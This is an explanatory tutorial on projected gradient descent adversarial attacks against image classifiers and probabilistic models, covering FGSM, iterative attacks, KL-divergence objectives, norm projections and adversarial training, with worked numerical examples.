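# Projected Gradient Descent as an Adversarial Attack, from Classifier Losses to Divergences Between Probability Distributions

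## Adversarial inputs, probability outputs and how distributions are compared

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm that searches for a small change to a machine-learning model's input that damages the output as much as possible. In each round, it calculates how changing each number in the input would affect the damage, moves the input a short way in the direction that increases the damage, and pulls the input back if the total change is too large. Researchers developed it to attack image classifiers, where damage means a wrong label. Many other models output a probability distribution with no known correct answer to compare it to. PGD also works against these models if the attacker can measure how far one distribution is from another, commonly with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

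### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that neural networks classified correctly and ran an optimiser to find the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded on every sample and every network they tried. AlexNet, an image-recognition network of the time, classified randomly chosen photographs all as "ostrich" after they were altered in ways that are hard to see.

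Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained how many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a model's output. If a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, an attacker can increase the sum by shifting each value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then increases by ε times the average absolute weight times the number of input values. With 150,000 input values and an average absolute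 weight of 0.01, shifting each value by only 0.007 increases the sum by 10.5. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. With an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, gave to a photograph.

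The idea of fooling a model through its inputs is older than these networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. They class it as evasion, which alters the inputs of a trained model, as opposed to poisoning, which tampers with training. They say that mitigating evasion needs more research, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still examines how widespread the weakness is.

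### The threat model and the budget

An attack is informative only if its rules are clear, since anyone can make a classifier fail by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a bus. A threat model states those rules. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, builds it from assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capabilities are the changes the adversary is allowed to make. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, concludes that a success rate has no meaning without a threat model and that success rates under different threat models are not comparable.

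For images the usual rule is a size limit. Write x for the clean input, δ for the perturbation that the attacker adds, and ε for the budget, the largest size that δ may have. The attacker may then submit any x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ is a norm, a way of turning a list of changes into one number. Two norms matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

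A perturbation budget ε cannot be interpreted without knowing which norm it uses. For example, in a two-pixel image, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04) has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.04 and an ℓ2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. With ε = 0.04, it is within the ℓ∞ limit but exceeds the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ∞ region is a square around the original image x, and the ℓ2 region is the largest disc that fits inside that square. The gap between the two regions grows with the number of pixels n, because a corner of the ℓ∞ region is a straight-line distance of √n × ε from x. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, that distance is 28ε.

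The budget is kept small because a small change should not alter the true class, so the model's answer should not change either. Carlini and his co-authors concede that norm limits match real attackers poorly, since someone disguising malware does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still runs. They defend the limits because a model that fails under such a narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, and because the rule is precise enough to test.

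Attacks are also useful when no attacker is expected. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have roughly a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A search for the worst case can find it directly.

In a white-box attack, the attacker can compute gradients through the full model, which in practice means having its architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for everything between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes white-box access as the most common setting in robustness research, because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement of a defence. Security engineers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs' principle, that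 a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works.

### The gradient with respect to the input

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of a chosen set of variables. In training, the data stay fixed, and the gradient with respect to the model's weights is used to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a neural network, can compute either gradient.

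For example, a two-pixel classifier might compute the score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.8 and return 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability of "cat" and the remainder as the probability of "dog". The clean input x = (0.5, 0.5), whose true label is "cat", has a score of 0.2 and a "cat" probability of 0.55. The loss is −log(probability of the true label), using natural logarithms here and below, and equals 0.60 for this input. Training would use its gradient with respect to the weights 4 and −2, which is (−0.23, −0.23). The gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1.80, 0.90), so an attacker should darken the first pixel and brighten the second to increase the loss.

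Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04, both pixels can move by the full amount, to (0.46, 0.54). The score drops to −0.04, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.49, and the label flips. With the same weights, image and ε but an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's best move is a step of length 0.04 along the gradient, which leaves the probability of "cat" at 0.505, so the label does not change.

Here one step finds the worst case because the score is linear in the pixels. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker has to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) state the general problem as finding the δ within the allowed set that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the weights, x the input and y the true label. They use PGD to search for this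 δ.

### Models that return distributions

The toy classifier returned two probabilities, which then determined the label, "cat" or "dog". Ordinary classifiers also produce probabilities, using a softmax, a final layer that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Szegedy and colleagues describe a network trained in the standard way as representing a conditional distribution of the label given the input.

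Other models return a probability density for a continuous quantity instead of a label. The area under the density curve over any range is the probability that the quantity falls in that range.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, an encoder that turns an input into a distribution over short lists of numbers known as latent codes, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution.
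- A normalizing flow sends samples from a simple distribution through a chain of invertible transformations, which makes it possible to compute the exact density of any point.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data a little at a time, and generates new data by starting from pure noise and repeating that step.

A VAE's encoder normally outputs a Gaussian, given as a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the code. Flows often serve as conditional density estimators, networks that take an observation and return a density over the unknown quantities behind it. For example, a flow can take a detector signal and return a density over the masses of two colliding stars. An attacker who changes the signal can shift that density.

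### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q, over outcomes i, is

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence D(p‖q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under p to its probability under q. For densities, this average is an integral instead of a sum. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the KL divergence is never negative, is zero only when p and q are identical, and is not a true distance, because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ.

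Two coins can have very different probability distributions. Coin A is fair, with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) for heads and tails, while coin B is biased, with (0.9, 0.1).

D(A‖B) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

D(B‖A) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The two divergences differ because tails are five times less likely under B than under A. That factor of five counts heavily in D(A‖B), which averages under A, where tails come up half the time. It counts for less in D(B‖A), because tails come up only a tenth of the time under B. If B never landed tails, D(A‖B) would be infinite, while D(B‖A) would only rise to log 2, about 0.693.

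In an attack, the two distributions are the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs. The forward KL is D(clean‖perturbed) and the reverse KL is D(perturbed‖clean). The choice between them affects what an attack finds, as a later section explains. Some researchers avoid the choice by averaging the two, which gives 0.439 for the two coins.

### The classifier's loss is already a divergence

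The standard loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ, where q is the model's prediction and y is the label written as a distribution. Such a label is "one-hot": it puts probability 1 on the correct class c and 0 on all the others. Expanding the KL divergence from the label to the prediction gives

D(y‖q) = Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ − Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ.

The first sum vanishes, since 1 · log 1 = 0 and, by convention, 0 · log 0 = 0. This leaves the cross-entropy, which reduces to −log q_c. *Representation Noising* (2024) works through the same substitution in an appendix. *Deep Learning and Geometric Deep Learning* (2023) explains more generally that the divergence and the cross-entropy differ by the entropy of the label, which measures how spread out the label is and is zero for a one-hot label. The identity does not hold for the reverse divergence, D(q‖y), which is infinite whenever the model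 gives any probability to a wrong class.

So an attacker who maximises the cross-entropy is already maximising a KL divergence, which moves the model's output away from a fixed label. In the two-pixel example, the loss of 0.60 was D(y‖q) at the clean input, and the ℓ∞ attack raised it to 0.71. To attack a model that has no labels, the attacker replaces y with the model's own output for the clean input and maximises, for instance, D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + δ)). *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) similarly uses PGD to maximise the symmetric KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussians for the clean and the perturbed image, within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 for pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and 0.05 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

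Replacing cross-entropy with a divergence means that the attack measures how far the output moves from the clean output, rather than its error against the true label. If the clean output is wrong, a perturbation that corrects it would therefore count as damage.

### When an attack counts as a success

A class attack succeeds when the label flips, so an evaluator can count successes over a test set and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. A divergence has no built-in threshold for success, and ranking attacks by divergence can give the opposite order from ranking them by flipped labels. In the two-pixel example, the successful attack moved the probability of "cat" from 0.55 to 0.49, which is a forward KL of 0.007. A perturbation that lowered a confident prediction from 0.99 to 0.55 would have a forward KL of 0.54, about 75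 times as much, without changing the label.

When outputs are continuous, there is no label whose change would show that an attack succeeded. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². It increases smoothly with that distance, from 0.005 when the means are a tenth of a standard deviation apart to 0.5 at one standard deviation and 4.5 at three. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, make the same observation about the images that a VAE reconstructs. Any perturbation changes them somewhat, and nothing corresponds to the step from one predicted class to another. The encoder's randomness adds a further difficulty, because even an unperturbed input gives a different reconstruction each time.

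They call a model r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original output. This restores a yes-or-no test, but someone has to choose r, and a value that is reasonable for handwritten digits may not suit other data. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) instead reports graded scores, without a cut-off, from an image-similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. A good attack keeps the similarity between the clean and perturbed inputs close to 1 while making the similarity between their reconstructions small.

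## The projected gradient descent attack, step by step

For an ℓ∞ budget, the problem that PGD tries to solve is to

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that cross-entropy loss is highest when the classifier predicts a wrong label with full confidence. The loss can therefore keep rising after the predicted label has changed.

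Finding an exact solution usually takes too much computation. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes an exact method that uses integer programming, with as many variables as the network has hidden units, but rules it out for training because it is too slow. Attackers instead replace the loss with a simpler function that they can maximise exactly.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

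Close to x, the loss is nearly a linear function of the perturbation:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to input value i. The first term does not depend on δ. The second is a weighted sum, which the attacker maximises as in any linear model, by shifting each value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The weights here are the gradient values, so the best perturbation is

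δ = ε · sign(g),

and the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient computation. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one, because an ℓ∞ budget gives every pixel its own allowance. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%, and that of a maxout network, a kind of deep network, to 89.4%.

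FGSM maximises the linear approximation of the loss exactly, but the real loss may differ from that approximation. Suppose the input is a single number and the loss is 1 − (δ − 0.1)², with ε = 0.3. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.99 and the gradient is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.3, where the loss is lower, at 0.96. Two steps of 0.05 would have reached the maximum at δ = 0.1.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that this bending is a particular problem for FGSM. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their output changes at a constant rate within a small region of inputs and at a different rate in the next. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more region borders than random directions did. A gradient measured at the clean image therefore stops being accurate sooner along the FGSM direction than along a random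 one.

Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are consistent with this. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked the image classifier Inception v3 with budgets from 2 to 128, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the accuracy at a budget of 2. Increasing the budget to 32 made almost no further difference, even though a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does.

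### Many small steps: the iterative method

In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues proposed taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. It starts at the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size. The Clip function returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

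*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) sets α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. This heuristic lets the image reach the edge of the allowed region without too much computation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) requires α ≥ ε/k for an attack with k steps. With a smaller α, an attack that starts at the clean image could not reach the edge.

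The iterative method also has a targeted version. ImageNet contains many similar classes, and Kurakin and his co-authors found it uninteresting to make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore aimed for the class that the network considered least likely for the clean image. Making a target class y* more probable is the same as lowering the cross-entropy computed with y* as the label, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus:

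xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y*))).

Iterating made the attack much stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested an Inception v3 network that classified about 78% of clean ImageNet images correctly. With ε = 16, one step towards the least likely class reduced accuracy to 29.5%, and the iterative version reduced it to 0.7%. They then trained a network on one-step adversarial images (adversarial training). Its accuracy was 73.9% under one-step attacks, close to its accuracy on clean images, but 1.5% under the iterative attack. Tests using only one-step attacks would have made this network seem almost immune to adversarial images.

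One-step attacks had another flaw, which Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images classified new FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They thought this happened because FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, and a network can learn to predict the label from that change. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks. For one-step tests, they recommended replacing the true label with the model's own most likely label. They also mentioned maximising the cross-entropy between the full output distributions for the clean and the perturbed image. This is equivalent to maximising the forward KL, because the two differ only by the entropy of the clean output, which δ does not change.

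### A random start and the full algorithm

Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, applied to the negative of the loss. This is why the attack is called "descent" even though it increases the loss. For an ℓ∞ budget, clipping each input value separately gives the closest allowed point, so the Clip function is already the projection. Other norms need other projections, which the next section covers.

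The main change in their attack was to start from a random point in the allowed region instead of the clean input. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives one reason for doing this during training. If every attack starts at the clean image, the network can learn a loss that is nearly flat there but steep a short distance away. Random starts also let an attacker run the search several times on the same input and keep the most damaging result.

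The whole attack, for inputs between 0 and 1, is:

```
given: model, loss L, clean input x, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T
untargeted attack:  y = true label,     s = +1
targeted attack:    y = desired label,  s = −1

δ ← random values, each uniform between −ε and ε
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(model(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + s · α · sign(g)          # step
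    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)               # project onto the budget
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x        # stay within valid inputs
return x + δ
```

If δ starts at zero, this is the basic iterative method. If also T = 1 and α = ε, it is FGSM. An attack with T steps requires T gradient computations, or RT with R random starts.

In practice, attack libraries use the name "PGD" differently. CleverHans has a single PGD class with a switch for the random start. Foolbox's documentation, *Gradient-based attacks*, uses "PGD" for the version without a random start and lists the random-start version separately. Two papers that both report PGD results may therefore have run different attacks. If the user supplies no label, the CleverHans code uses the class that the model predicts for the clean input.

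### A worked example

This example uses a classifier with two inputs, weights w = (2, −1) and no bias. Its logit, the score it converts into a probability, is 2x₁ − x₂, and it predicts class 1 when the logit is positive. The clean input is (0.5, 0.2), and its true class is 1. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so the allowed region is a box with x₁ from 0.2 to 0.8 and x₂ from −0.1 to 0.5. The step size is 0.2, and the attack starts at the clean input to keep the arithmetic simple.

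The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input is (p − 1)w, where p is the probability of class 1. At the clean input p is 0.69, so the gradient is −0.31 × (2, −1) = (−0.62, 0.31). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the first step lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2. At the new point the gradient is (−0.90, 0.45), which is larger but has the same signs, so the second step goes in the same direction.

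| | Before projection | After projection | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Step 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Step 2 | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The second step takes both values 0.1 beyond the box, and the projection moves them back to the corner (0.2, 0.5). Without the projection the logit would have been −0.4, which would overstate what an attacker with this budget can do. The logit at the corner is still negative, so the predicted class flips. After a third step, the projection would return the input to the same corner, so the attack has converged.

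For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst case directly. Changing the input by δ changes the logit by w·δ, and the most negative value that w·δ can take when every |δᵢ| ≤ ε is −ε‖w‖₁. The lowest logit that the attacker can reach is therefore

w·x − ε‖w‖₁ = 0.8 − 0.3 × (2 + 1) = −0.1,

which matches the result of the attack. It also gives the smallest budget that can bring this classifier to its decision boundary, 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) contains a short proof of the same kind of formula, in which the attacker moves the input directly against the weights.

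FGSM would have reached the corner in one step, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this makes FGSM exact for logistic regression. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks have no formula for the worst-case perturbation, so an attacker cannot use one to check whether PGD has found it.

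### Training against the attack: the min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks as well as to attack them. They defined a robust network as one that solves

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The order matters, as *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and can tailor δ to the finished weights. If the inner maximum were small for every input, no allowed perturbation could do much damage, whatever method the attacker used.

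Each training step runs PGD on a batch of inputs and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined as a maximum, justifies this method. If a single perturbation maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Mądry and his co-authors acknowledged that neither condition held for their networks, and relied on the observation that the loss fell during training. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* later gave a counterexample to a corollary in their paper, showing that a training step computed at an optimal perturbation can increase the worst-case loss. This can happen when two perturbations are equally bad, because a change in the weights that lowers the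 loss on one may raise it on the other.

Another objection concerns the loss itself. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that it is a fundamental mistake for attacker and defender to compete over a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which stands in for the classification errors that matter. Suppose there are three classes. One perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, so the loss is 0.92 but the prediction is still right. Another gives the true class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so the loss is only 0.80 but the prediction is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

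Even so, training on PGD examples worked much better than training on FGSM examples. The table shows a wide network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale.

| Trained on | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

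The middle row shows label leaking again. The network classifies FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, but PGD defeats it completely. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starts. The 89% and 46% results are from 2017, and a later section covers the robust accuracy of current models.

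Network size also affected whether adversarial training worked. Kurakin and colleagues had trained on iterative adversarial examples on ImageNet, saw no benefit, and suspected that they needed much larger models. Mądry and his co-authors found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, while larger ones learned to resist the attack.

### The restart experiment

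Training against PGD makes sense only if PGD comes close to solving the inner problem. That was not obvious, because the loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, points where every small change lowers the loss although a higher point may exist elsewhere. To examine this, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 10⁵ random points in the allowed region around each image. They let every run continue until the loss stopped rising, and repeated the experiment on normally trained and PGD-trained networks.

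The runs ended in different places. In a separate comparison, the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss halfway between two maxima was noticeably lower than at either end, so these were separate peaks. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the clean image, a direction in which FGSM never steps. But for each image and network, the final loss values formed a narrow cluster without outliers, and the cluster was much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

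Restarts still helped despite the similar loss values, because two inputs with nearly the same loss can get different labels. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, 40-step PGD left 93.2% of the digits correctly classified with one start and 90.4% with 20. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the extra starts found errors on about 280 digits that the single start had missed.

The shape of the loss curves is also a poor guide to a network's robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model. The average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps before the label flipped distinguished the networks better.

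### The first-order conjecture

Because the peaks had similar heights, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If they were right, a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They considered robustness to first-order attacks broad enough for practical purposes, since first-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning.

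They had shown only that PGD with random starts reached similar loss values on ten images, and that networks trained against PGD also withstood the other attacks they tried. Those attacks were not very different from PGD. They included FGSM, perturbations computed on other networks, and a targeted version of PGD. Another attack used a loss function from Carlini and Wagner, two researchers who had developed strong attacks, but it still used PGD as the optimiser. None of these was an independent first-order method that might have found higher loss values.

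They also said that their experiments did not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss, although such maxima seemed hard to find with first-order methods. Later descriptions sometimes drop this caveat. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says they argued that PGD can find the worst-case perturbation.

Even 10⁵ random starts cover very little of the allowed region. PGD reaches a particular maximum only if it starts in that maximum's basin, the set of points from which the steps lead up to it. Suppose the basin of a very high peak is itself a box and covers 98% of the allowed range of every pixel in a 784-pixel MNIST image. It then fills 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the region's volume, or about one part in 7.6 million, and 10⁵ random starts have about a 1% chance of landing in it even once. If it covers half of each pixel's range, it fills about 10⁻²³⁶ of the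 volume. Real basins are not boxes, but the calculation shows that every random start can miss a basin even if it is wide in every direction. The runs also share the same loss and step rule, so anything that leads one of them away from a high peak is likely to affect the others too.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked a normally trained ImageNet network with ε = 16. The untargeted iterative attack left 25.9% of the images correctly classified, while the attack aimed at the least likely class left 0.7%. Both attacks started at the clean image and searched the same region with the same step size and number of steps. So for at least a quarter of the images, the region contained a misclassified point that the targeted attack found and the untargeted attack missed.

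## Choosing the step, the projection, the start and the stopping point

PGD leaves several settings to the user, so two people can run it on the same network with the same budget and get very different results. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) by testing networks whose training constrained their output scores. Some of these networks seemed robust under PGD with default settings, but when the researchers searched over many combinations of settings, with many random restarts, they found adversarial examples that the default attack had missed.

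### The steepest step under each norm

A small step v from the current input raises the loss by about g·v, where g is the gradient. The attacker wants the step of size α that raises the loss most. This step depends on the norm used to measure size.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best step is the one that the fast gradient sign method takes, v = α · sign(g).

Under the ℓ2 norm, g·v equals the length of g times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. If the length of v is fixed at α, g·v is largest when v points in the same direction as g, so v = α · g/‖g‖₂.

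The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so all the input values share one limit on their total change. Changing value i by one unit can raise the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker should put the whole change into the value with the largest |gᵢ|.

Maini, Wong and Kolter list the same three directions, as standard results, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). For the two-input logistic classifier from the previous section, whose gradient at the clean input is (−0.62, 0.31), a step of size 0.2 looks like this:

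| Norm | Step | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, 0.2) | 0.19 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.179, 0.089) | 0.14 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.12 |

The ℓ1 version of PGD changes one value per step, which is very slow on an image with thousands of values. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh called it highly inefficient and proposed an attack named SLIDE instead. At each step, SLIDE takes a fixed share of the values, those with the largest gradients, and changes them all by the same amount. The default share is 1%, or about 31 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

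*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) partly justified changing several values at once. A common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, but a pixel value between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1. The best single step therefore pushes the value with the largest gradient to its limit, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. A random value can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values. The exact calculation gives 24.7.

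### Why the step ignores the gradient's length

Ordinary gradient ascent adds α · g to the input, so the step is short whenever the gradient is small. Input gradients are often tiny. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* measured gradients with ℓ2 lengths from 0.003 down to 0.000002 on images with 3,072 values. A standard ℓ2 budget for such images is 0.5. With α = 1 and an unchanging gradient, an attacker would need about 170 steps to travel that distance with the largest of these gradients and 250,000 with the smallest.

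For a logistic classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is (p − 1)w, where p is the probability of the true class and w is the weight vector. If p is 0.9999, the gradient is a ten-thousandth the size of the weights, though following it still lowers the logit. Raw gradient steps are therefore shortest on the inputs that the model classifies most confidently, where the attack usually has furthest to go.

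A larger α does not solve the problem, because the measured gradient lengths differ by a factor of 1,500, and a value that suits one image would move another across the whole allowed region. Taking the sign of the gradient or dividing it by its length fixes the step's distance in advance and uses the gradient only for direction. This works for any gradient that is not exactly zero. A later section explains how to start an attack when the gradient is zero.

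Normalising also has the drawback that steps stay the same length near a smooth maximum, so the iterates can jump back and forth over it. Raw steps shrink with the gradient there, which can let the iterates settle.

### Projecting back into the ball

The projection returns the closest allowed perturbation in straight-line distance, whichever norm defines the budget. The set of allowed perturbations is called a ball, although under the ℓ∞ norm it has the shape of a box.

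For ℓ∞, the projection is the clipping described earlier. For ℓ2, the attacker multiplies the perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ if its length exceeds ε, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

The ℓ1 projection, called soft thresholding, moves every value of δ towards zero by the same amount λ, and sets to zero any value whose absolute value is smaller than λ. The attacker chooses λ so that the resulting absolute values add up to exactly ε. For δ = (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) and ε = 0.5, λ is 0.2 and the result is (0.3, −0.2, 0). Halving all three values would also make their absolute values add up to 0.5, but the result, (0.25, −0.2, 0.05), is further from δ, at a Euclidean distance of 0.32 instead of 0.30.

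The surviving values are all reduced by the same amount because the projection minimises the squared distance to δ. If one had been cut by more than another, moving a little of the budget from the value with the smaller cut to the value with the larger cut would bring the result closer to δ. Finding λ requires sorting the values, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of values.

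### The valid pixel range

The perturbed image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The allowed region is the overlap of the ball and this range, and the correct projection gives the closest point in the overlap.

For ℓ∞, the overlap is a smaller box in which value i ranges from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Clipping to the ball and then to the valid range gives the same result as clipping once to this interval, so the two-line version in Athalye's example code is correct.

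For the other norms, projecting onto the norm ball and then clipping to the valid range can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose two pixels have values x = (0.9, 0.5), the ℓ1 budget is 0.3, and a step has brought δ to (0.4, 0.3). Soft thresholding gives (0.2, 0.1). The first pixel can rise only by 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses 0.2 of the budget. The exact projection is (0.1, 0.2), which uses all 0.3 by allocating the remaining 0.1 to the second pixel.

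The sequential result is still an allowed image, since clipping only moves values back towards x. In a proof, Croce and Hein identify two cases where it is also exact: when δ was within the ℓ1 budget before any projection, and when projecting onto the ball already gives a valid image. Otherwise, under weak conditions, the result is strictly closer to the clean image than the exact projection is, and the attack cannot reach some of the allowed images.

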